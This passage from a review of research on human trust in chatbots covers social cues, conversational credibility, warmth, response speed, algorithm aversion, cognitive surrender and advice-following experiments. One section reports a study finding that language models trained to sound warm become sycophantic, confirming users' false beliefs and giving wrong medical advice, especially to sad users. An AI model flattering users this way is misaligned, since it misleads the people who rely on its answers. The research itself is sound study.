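The story of the secretary who asked for privacy while using ELIZA is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, so her request doesn't show that she thought the program understood her. It shows even less about whether she trusted the program's accuracy, since ELIZA gave her no facts or advice to follow. But it does suggest that a person can know she is using a machine and still treat it a little like a confidant.

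### Social rules applied to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, led the work of testing such observations in experiments. They took established findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the findings still held. They summarized the results with the phrase "computers are social actors".

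In the best-known experiment, Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney (1999) had participants take a lesson from a computer, which then displayed praise for its own performance. Some participants rated the lesson on the same computer, and others on a different computer or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave more favourable ratings, much as people usually soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for their opinion.

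An experiment on teamwork measured reliance more directly. Nass, B. J. Fogg and Moon (1996) had people rank items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discuss the ranking with a computer, and then revise it. Participants who were told that they and the computer were a team moved closer to its ranking and thought better of its information than those who believed they were working separately, although the computer did the same job for both groups.

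When researchers asked, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass and Moon (2000) therefore argued that people apply social rules without thinking, and that a few cues are enough to trigger habits they learned with other people. The cues are that the machine uses words, responds to what the person just did, and does a job that people used to do. A modern chatbot provides these cues far more fully than a tutoring program from the 1990s.

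*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a rival theory, the threshold model of social influence. According to this model, people's automatic reactions are the same whether they think they are dealing with a person or a program, but their deliberate social responses are stronger when they believe the other party is human. If the model is right, Nass's experiments may be weak evidence about decisions such as whether to follow medical advice, because those are usually deliberate, while politeness in a questionnaire could be automatic.

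In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and failed to reproduce the result. She suggested that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it is familiar. If so, the response to chatbots might also fade, and studies of people's first encounters would overstate the effect on someone like the administrator, who has used her chatbot for months. But the original result may have been due to chance, and one failed repetition can't show whether the effect disappeared or never existed. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness to the chatbot grew rather than faded over five days, though that may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

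### The same information as a conversation and as a page

People may believe the same information more readily when it seems to come from a chatbot than when it comes from a page. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two experiments in which participants rated the credibility of information that appeared to come from a text chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopaedia. They were worse at detecting inaccuracies in the conversational versions. Social presence, the sense of being with a social being, partly explained the effect.

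Participants in these experiments watched or listened to what looked like someone else's session instead of conversing themselves. The researchers argue that taking part would strengthen the effect of conversation by increasing the sense of company. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports a similar comparison of true and false health texts. Participants rated the true texts more credible than the false ones in every format, and on average they rated a conversation with a language model no higher than an article. But they found the false texts more credible as a conversation than as an article. Results for the discussion forum were similar, and it had the highest ratings overall. Since people write forum posts, the conversational format may make false claims more believable whether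 or not a machine is involved.

A chatbot also answers the user's exact question, whereas a search engine returns pages that the user has to compare and apply to her own case. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reviews several experiments on this difference. In one, by Liang and colleagues, people did 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing Chat and Bing Search. They performed no better with the chatbot, but they felt more successful, made less effort and were more satisfied. In another, by Spatharioti and colleagues, people who researched products with a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong. In a third, some participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "made sense".

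None of this requires people to treat the chatbot as a person. Someone who reads five web pages sees where they disagree, while a single fluent reply shows no disagreement unless the model includes it. The administrator could come to rely on her chatbot because it saves effort, even if it had no personality. Saving effort can also be worthwhile. Si and colleagues found that people who checked claims with a chatbot's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia and about as accurate overall, although they did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

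### False health claims from a conversational assistant

People stereotype machines as more objective and accurate than people, but also as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgements or detect emotion. Researchers call the second stereotype the negative machine heuristic, where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that people apply without much thought. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether conversational delivery weakens this negative stereotype and so leads people to believe false information.

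The researchers told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a set and received a reply containing false information, in either a highly conversational or a much less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

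The highly conversational version received higher ratings, although its information was just as false. Participants who saw it were also less inclined to think of the machine as mechanical and incapable of judgement, which accounted for the extra trust. Sundar offers another reason in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a news release from Pennsylvania State University. He says a conversational reply is so specific to the user's question that it seems tailored to them. Tailoring replies to the person rather than the question had mixed effects in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

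Liao and Sundar also randomly varied what participants could do to verify the reply. The four versions were:

- no means of verification
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants had to click before continuing
- a button that they could click if they wanted to check the information

The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate. Nearly half the participants who had the option to verify used it.

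People who chose to click may already have doubted the reply, so clicking may not explain all of their doubt. The compulsory button is a fairer test because chance decided who had to press it. A harder problem for practical use is that every reply in the experiment was false. Any increase in scepticism therefore counted as an improvement, and the researchers couldn't see whether the buttons would also make people reject correct answers. Participants also only rated the credibility of claims, such as one about ginger, which is easier than choosing a treatment based on them.

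### Whether warmth makes people follow wrong answers

Conversational delivery combines several cues, and researchers have often tried to isolate warmth. Earlier results conflict. According to the review by Yazan and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues found that people saw less risk in a warm chatbot but were no more willing to accept it. Takayanagi and colleagues found that users trusted an extroverted chatbot more as a financial adviser, even though it gave worse guidance.

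Yazan and colleagues then ran their own experiment, giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, but some participants saw a reply that named a species of mosquito.

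Participants used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm replies gave the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to talk further. Participants could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

The odds of agreeing with the chatbot are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. An odds ratio of 1 means that warmth made no difference. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%. Converting the coefficients that Yazan and colleagues report into odds ratios gives these figures:

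| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm compared with neutral | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
| Chose the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 |
| Visited another AI source | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.75 |
| Visited an ordinary website | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.11 |

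In a study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers, but it raised agreement with right answers by nearly the same amount. Only one of these increases was statistically significant, though both were close to the threshold. The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but it seems to modestly increase agreement in general, which does harm only when the chatbot is wrong. Even this general effect is uncertain, because it was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together.

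Agreeing with the chatbot's wrong answers also didn't clearly reduce the number of questions participants got right. With four options, someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

The results are too imprecise to show whether warmth affects checking, since the intervals include both large increases and large decreases. Checking depended far more on individual habits, with 82 of the 199 participants visiting ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit other sources. Pyae's survey, which relied on self-reported checking, had found almost no such link.

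### Warmth, tailoring and advice against experts

A second experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) had a chatbot argue against human experts. Participants read about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked the chatbot questions, heard its counterarguments, and made the decision and the rating again.

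The chatbot gave everyone the same arguments, but the researchers varied the delivery. Warm versions praised the question and added emojis. Contextualised versions said they would explain the issue in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and used suitable analogies. Some participants had a chatbot with both features, and others had one with neither.

Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed people's trust in the chatbot or their decision about the budget. In an analysis of 380 participants, 56% of those who had first sided with the experts changed their decision, and final decisions were similar across all four versions of the chatbot. Delivery did affect confidence in the experts. More than half the participants lost confidence in them after using the plain, neutral chatbot or the one with both features, compared with 42% to 44% when the chatbot was only warm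 or only contextualised. An analysis of 407 participants led to the same conclusions about delivery.

Yazan and colleagues suspect that a single added feature felt out of place. Participants already rated the neutral versions 4.45 out of 7 for warmth, so more friendliness may have seemed excessive, and a sudden reference to someone's hobbies may have seemed odd without a friendly tone. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants how natural the replies felt. They also cannot separate the effect of delivery from the effects of differences in the replies' length and readability.

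Participants who had more trust in the chatbot's competence were more likely to side with it against the experts. Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable a person feels relying on something, did not predict the decision. The researchers explain this with the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that people judge others by warmth and competence. People may like someone who seems warm but incompetent, but they are less likely to defer to them. The decision also depended on whether the experts had exaggerated certain risks, and a pleasant manner does little to help answer that question of knowledge.

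The link between competence and reliance doesn't show that one caused the other, because participants rated their trust after they had made the decision. Someone who has just reversed her decision on a chatbot's advice has a reason to call it competent. The two kinds of trust were also strongly correlated (about 0.75), so it is hard to estimate their separate effects.

The 56% who changed their minds should not be counted as overreliant. The scenario had no correct answer, and no comparison group got the same arguments from a leaflet or a person. Some participants may have changed their minds because they found the arguments convincing.

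The same team's two experiments also had conflicting results for knowledgeable users. In the multiple-choice experiment, people who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the flood-barrier experiment, those who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to follow it. One difference is that participants could look up a tigress in the first experiment but not the invented city in the second. Knowing how chatbots fail may help people only when they can check the answers elsewhere.

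### Voice and speed

A voice carries information about a speaker that text leaves out, and some of it is misleading when the speaker is a machine. Nass, Moon and Nancy Green (1997) had computers teach with either a male or a female recorded voice. The lessons were the same, but participants thought the male-voiced computer taught better about computers and the female-voiced one taught better about love and relationships. A voice can therefore evoke stereotypes about people that raise or lower trust depending on the topic.

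In experiments that compared a voice assistant with an encyclopaedia, listeners were worse than readers of static text at detecting inaccuracies, but some of the difference may arise because speech takes more effort to check. A fairer test of the voice as a social cue would give everyone a transcript.

Response speed is another cue, even in a text chatbot. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had participants watch humans or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident they were in each one. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants inferred more confidence from quicker answers, even when this was unjustified.

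Most people answer more quickly when they are sure, so it is often reasonable to judge a person's confidence by their speed. A chatbot's speed also depends on the length of the reply, how busy the servers are and how much computation the developer allows. Some models do spend longer on harder problems, so a delay can be a sign of difficulty, but users rarely know what caused it. If the administrator's chatbot answers a question about parental leave as quickly as one about public holidays, she learns little about which answer to check.

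Colombatto notes that people use an adviser's apparent confidence to decide how much to trust the advice. Speed therefore probably affects trust, but her participants rated confidence, not trust, and they were watching decisions rather than taking advice. Researchers could test whether speed affects trust by randomly delaying some of a chatbot's answers and counting how many wrong answers people follow with and without the delay.

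### Training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate

In the experiments by Yazan and colleagues, the warm and neutral chatbots gave the same information and differed only in tone. Developers who want a friendlier product may instead train the model to be warmer, which can also change the information it gives.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested five language models to see how warmth affects accuracy and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers retrained each model to sound warmer and compared the warm version with the original, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026).

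On tasks where mistakes have consequences, the warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Their errors included incorrect medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. The researchers' summary gives the example of the myth that coughing helps during a heart attack, which most models call a hoax but a warmer one might describe as an "interesting response".

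The warm models performed as well as the originals on standard tests, so the retraining had not damaged their general abilities. A developer who looked only at those tests would miss the problem. The errors appeared in exchanges more like ordinary conversation, where friendly people often soften corrections or leave them out. A likely explanation is that a model trained to imitate a friendly manner may learn to do the same.

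Warmth could therefore harm users in two ways, by making chatbots give more wrong answers and by making people more likely to accept them. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and a user accepts half of those wrong answers, leaving her with five errors. If training for warmth raises the number of wrong answers to 20, she accepts ten. If the warm tone also doubles the odds that she accepts a wrong answer, she accepts about 13. Most of the increase comes from the model's lower accuracy, which also has stronger evidence behind it. The last step is much less certain, because the effect on agreement comes from one experiment that had a borderline result and produced warmth in a different way.

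Users who are sad may especially want a warm reply, but that is also when warmth most often led these models to agree with a false belief.

### Trust in human and artificial partners

Zhou and colleagues provide evidence against a simple version of the idea that people trust chatbots because they treat them as human. If people do, trust should depend on how human the chatbot seems. The researchers reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to a human partner and to an artificial one, such as a chatbot, virtual character or robot, that performed the task equally well. They pooled results from 146 of the studies, which averaged about 164 participants each.

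| Response | Artificial partner compared with human partner |
|---|---|
| Helpful or generous behaviour towards the partner | Much lower |
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | Much lower |
| Perceived competence | Somewhat lower |
| Perceived likeability | Somewhat lower |
| Sense that the partner is socially present | Slightly lower |
| Trust shown in behaviour | No significant difference |
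| Trust reported in questionnaires | No significant difference |
| Disclosing personal information | No significant difference |

People trusted the artificial partners about as much as the human ones, though they found the artificial ones less likeable, less competent and less socially present. Trust evidently doesn't require people to see a machine as a social equal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conversation raises trust mainly by making a machine seem human. The evidence for equal trust is stronger for behaviour, such as taking a risk that depends on the partner, than for questionnaires, where the results were inconclusive.

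The review is consistent with human-like conversation affecting trust. Zhou and colleagues compared machines with people, whereas nearly all the experiments earlier in this section compared a more conversational machine with a less conversational one. A machine could gain trust by becoming more conversational and still be trusted no more than a person. The researchers also matched partners on performance. Outside an experiment, a chatbot may be less reliable than a knowledgeable colleague, so trusting them equally may be a mistake.

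The averages also combine different situations. Participants liked artificial partners less than human ones in games and service encounters, but not significantly less in teaching or in interactions centred on communication. The difference also disappeared when the two partners looked alike. A person and a chatbot look much the same when both send typed messages, so the average gap in likeability probably overstates the gap for text chatbots.

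## Taking the machine's answer as one's own

When a machine's answer differs from their own, people can keep their answer, switch to the machine's, or settle somewhere in between. They may trust machines about as much as they trust one another, but that doesn't show which of these they do. Psychologists were measuring this choice with human advisers long before chatbots existed.

### How far people move towards advice

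In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the administrator guesses that 40 colleagues will be on leave in the last week of August, and the chatbot estimates 60. If she settles on 45, she has moved 5 of a possible 20, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure. If she reacted against the advice and lowered her guess to 35, the weight would be −0.25.

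Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. They would usually do better to go halfway, because their errors and the adviser's partly cancel. If an administrator guesses that 40 colleagues are on leave, a chatbot's answer is 60, and the true number is 52, the administrator is 12 too low and the chatbot 8 too high, but the average of their answers is only 2 out.

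Halfway is the right distance only when both estimates are equally good. If the two make independent errors and neither leans high or low, the most accurate mix gives the advice this weight:

best weight = e² / (e² + m²)

Here e is the size of the person's typical error and m the size of the machine's. If the administrator is typically out by 12 and the chatbot by 6, the best weight on the chatbot's answer is 144/180, or 0.8. Someone who moves four fifths of the way towards a chatbot's answer is therefore not necessarily gullible.

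An average weight on advice of a third can mean that everyone moved a third of the way toward the advice, or that one person in three adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. The measure also requires a first estimate. Experimenters ask for one, but chatbot users often ask the machine before forming a view, so they have no estimate of their own to compare with its answer.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

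For several years, psychologists disagreed about whether people give a machine's advice too little weight or more than they give a person's. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

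In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to the same advice on numerical estimates when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

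The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the machine make mistakes and Logg's had not. Trust also fell sharply after a visible error in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, which supports this explanation. Most chatbot users are probably more like Logg's participants, since they can easily miss a fluent error.

In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and didn't think the task required treating people as individuals. If either condition was not met, they preferred a human. On this account, people would welcome AI for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy. But many of these studies measured preferences, and people who say they would rather have a human adviser may still do what a chatbot suggests.

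### Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender

On a question with one right answer, people can't move partway toward a chatbot's answer, so Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, counted how often people adopted it. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repetition of the first.

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, or System 1, and slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, propose adding AI as System 3, which operates outside the head. People engage in cognitive offloading when they hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the whole, as they do with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation.

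Each participant answered seven questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

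Participants with the chatbot opened it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they never opened it. Participants with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although it was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

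The 79.8% includes wrong answers that participants would have given anyway, such as "ten cents". The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people think of by themselves, and people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm.

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, they got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Participants who opened the chat at least twice did much better when the chatbot was right and much worse when it was wrong, with or without a time limit. Those with the time limit got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With a correct chatbot, they did far better than people who had unlimited time but no chatbot. The time limit didn't reliably change how well people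 told right advice from wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective rather than just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave combined pay and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

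Participants who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and accepted more of its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to accept them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also accepted fewer wrong answers overall, but in the first experiment this was mainly because they opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably less likely to accept a wrong answer.

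Shaw and Nave classified every case in which a participant consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted 73.2% of these cases as surrender, because the participant followed the answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the participant rejected it and answered correctly. In the other 7.1%, the participant rejected it but still answered incorrectly. They inferred participants' state of mind from their answers. A participant who thought for two minutes and made the same mistake as the chatbot counts as having surrendered, just as an operator who misses a fault may count as complacent regardless of what they were doing. The experiments clearly show that people's accuracy follows the chatbot's, but they are weaker evidence of how hard people were thinking.

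### How accurate the machine must be

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better system may be the best thing to do. Their own figures make it possible to test this. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share a of questions, and people follow it as often as they did in the first experiment. When it is right, they get 92.7% right. When it is wrong, they reject its answer 20.2% of the time, so they get at most 20.2% right. Following it pays if

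0.927a + 0.202(1 − a) > 0.458

which holds when a is above about 35%. If about a quarter of those who reject a wrong answer then give another wrong one, as happened across the three experiments, the threshold rises to about 40%.

The 45.8% comes from people who had no chatbot, and those who chose to open it may have been worse at the questions. But the rates imply that participants got roughly 45% right on the questions where they left the chat closed, so ability doesn't seem to have had much effect on that choice. A second calculation avoids the problem by comparing whole randomly assigned groups. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. Access therefore improves overall accuracy if the chatbot is right on more than 14.3/(14.3 + 25.2), or 36%, of questions.

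| Experiment | Right without the chatbot | Right when it was correct | Right when it was wrong | Accuracy at which access pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

In the first experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time, well above 36%. Participants who had it got about 51% of the questions right overall, five percentage points more than those who worked alone, so the people who surrendered to it were, on average, better off for having it.

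The concession therefore holds for most of Shaw and Nave's participants, but not for those who received pay and feedback. These participants did well enough alone that the chatbot had to be right 53% of the time to help them, and it was right less often than that. They got 63.3% of the questions right with the chatbot and 64.2% without it. They also had the most reason to know that it wasn't helping, because they saw a result after every answer.

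The threshold depends heavily on how good the person is. If people followed the chatbot at the rates in the first experiment, it would have to reach these levels:

| Person's accuracy alone | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14% to 19% |
| 45.8% | 35% to 40% |
| 70% | 69% to 71% |
| 90% | 96% to 97% |

The administrator, who knows the leave rules well, is right 90% of the time alone. She would do worse using a chatbot that is right 95% of the time if she rejected its answers no more skilfully than Shaw and Nave's participants did. A new colleague who is right 30% of the time would gain a great deal from the same chatbot. Real experts presumably spot more of the errors, so the chatbot would not need to be as accurate to help them.

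People may even reject too many of a good chatbot's answers. Someone who accepts every answer is right as often as the chatbot. Participants in the first experiment rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's right answers. With a chatbot that is right more than about 73% of the time, they would lose more right answers this way than they gained by catching errors. Carla, who followed all 100 answers, scored higher than Ben for the same reason.

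These calculations use rates that Shaw and Nave measured with a chatbot designed to be wrong half the time. People would have less reason to suspect a more reliable chatbot and might accept nearly all of its errors. If they followed it blindly, the threshold would be their own accuracy, which was 46% for the average participant. The rates also come from puzzles designed to prompt a wrong first guess, and people might reject a chatbot's wrong answer more often if it didn't match their own first guess.

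The benefit of correct advice can also be much smaller than it was here. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students at the start of their training, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations. If correct advice adds nothing, following the AI does more harm than good at any error rate above zero. But a trial of this size could easily have missed a modest benefit, so following the AI probably can help overall, but only if its error rate is low.

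The arithmetic also leaves out the stakes and the effort of checking. A bat-and-ball answer takes seconds to check by adding the two prices, so accepting it unchecked made less sense in the third experiment, where some participants had money at stake, than in the first.

### Saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this option, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

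In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. About one request in ten failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers that the model had given earlier. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results without money, followed by the results with money in brackets.

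| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, AI on request | 17% (21%) | 1% (2%) | 28% (33%) | 10% (17%) |
| Third, AI on request, reminders of the payments | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) | 28% (27%) | 11% (16%) |
| Fourth, AI answer shown automatically | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) | 27% (27%) | 7% (14%) |

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that money would make people more willing to decline questions, but that AI would weaken this effect. They found no such interaction in any of the three experiments. When participants had AI, money made them ask it less often and answer more questions correctly, but not enough to prevent losses. In the third experiment, participants facing payments would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. They could have avoided any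 loss by declining every question.

The second experiment also asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions that participants got right. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. Asking about confidence may have changed behaviour, since people without AI declined to answer only about half as often as in the other experiments.

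The AI was almost always wrong on the chosen questions, so its help can't explain why people stopped declining to answer. The harm is also clear, since some participants must have given up answers they would have got right alone. People did not recognise bad answers, even with money at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues go further and argue that the change "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". The tool they used was unreliable, but whether a person delegates sensibly depends on what she can know at the time. Nobody told participants that the questions were a trap. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Someone who has found chatbots good at film trivia, and doesn't know what colour the uniform was, has a decent reason to give the chatbot's answer. That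 answer also gives her some evidence she lacked before, so "I don't know" is no longer obviously the right reply.

The fall from 44% to 3% therefore doesn't measure how much judgement people lose. With an AI that was usually right, people would probably decline just as rarely, and they would be right to. The experiments can't confirm this because they included no reliable AI, and they can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The confidence of 75.9 in answers that were usually wrong is better evidence of a mistake, because a single unverified reply about an obscure detail shouldn't make anyone that sure.

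Capraro told IBM Think that participants seemed to be outsourcing the judgement altogether rather than integrating a second opinion. He and his co-authors contrast this with the usual finding that people move their estimates a third of the way towards an adviser's. But those older experiments asked people for a first estimate, and many of the film fans had none to defend. The study also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person. Such a group might have stopped saying "I don't know" too, especially if the person sounded sure. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed and covers only one kind of question.

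### Advice on health, careers and relationships

People might be more careful with advice about their own lives than with a question about a film, where a wrong answer costs a few cents. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a health, career or relationship matter, or about their hobbies if they were randomly assigned to the control group. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed any advice.

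Among those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had only talked about their hobbies. Only the 16-point difference depends on having sought personal advice. The rest may reflect small suggestions that are easy to adopt, or people's readiness to say yes.

People followed advice on health (73.0%) more often than advice on relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). They were not much more cautious about serious matters. Of those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate did not differ reliably between low-stakes and high-stakes advice. The researchers did not assign people to mild or severe problems, so these are correlations.

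Participants whose chatbot had personal details about them followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%). But in a trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalisation lowered people's stated readiness to take advice after the first conversation. The difference may be because the first study asked people what they had done, while the trial asked what they intended to do.

People can follow advice this often without deferring to it. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and they don't know who had already planned to take the same step or had thought the advice over and agreed. The advice was also rarely dangerous. A safeguard caught potentially harmful content in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and without it 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. *When AI Gives Advice*, a pair of studies with 210 participants,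 found that experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted replies on Reddit. If a person's alternative is an online forum, following the chatbot may be a reasonable choice.

The evidence on whether advice leaves people better off is less encouraging. Receiving personal advice temporarily lowered well-being, and at the follow-up the recipients were no better or worse off than people who had talked about hobbies. Participants with a personalised chatbot reported higher well-being than those with an impersonal one. The control group also had a friendly 20-minute conversation, though, so the trial can't show whether advice is better than no contact with a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. Users may find such advice easy to follow because it agrees with what they wanted to do.

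### Whether people weigh the reasons

People who follow advice may find the reasons convincing or simply accept the recommendation. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) designed three experiments to separate the two in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and kindness. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one.

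In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o and labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. The label had no detectable effect on this difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. People's opinion of an adviser may therefore not predict how much the advice influences them, which limits what we can learn about aversion from studies of stated preference.

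In the second experiment, 490 people had a chance to form an opinion of the chatbot before it advised them on the moral question. For half of them, it answered practical questions with nonsense, such as telling someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and keep three kinds of potted plant. These participants rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but its moral advice influenced them just as much. Dietvorst's work suggests that they would have discounted it. Perhaps they judged the moral advice by itself, and it read well.

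In the third experiment, the chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. In the absurd version, it warned that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Sensible reasons and no reasons were about equally persuasive, and together these two groups moved 8 points towards the selfish option. Participants given absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way, which Landes and colleagues had not predicted. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show how many individuals rejected the advice.

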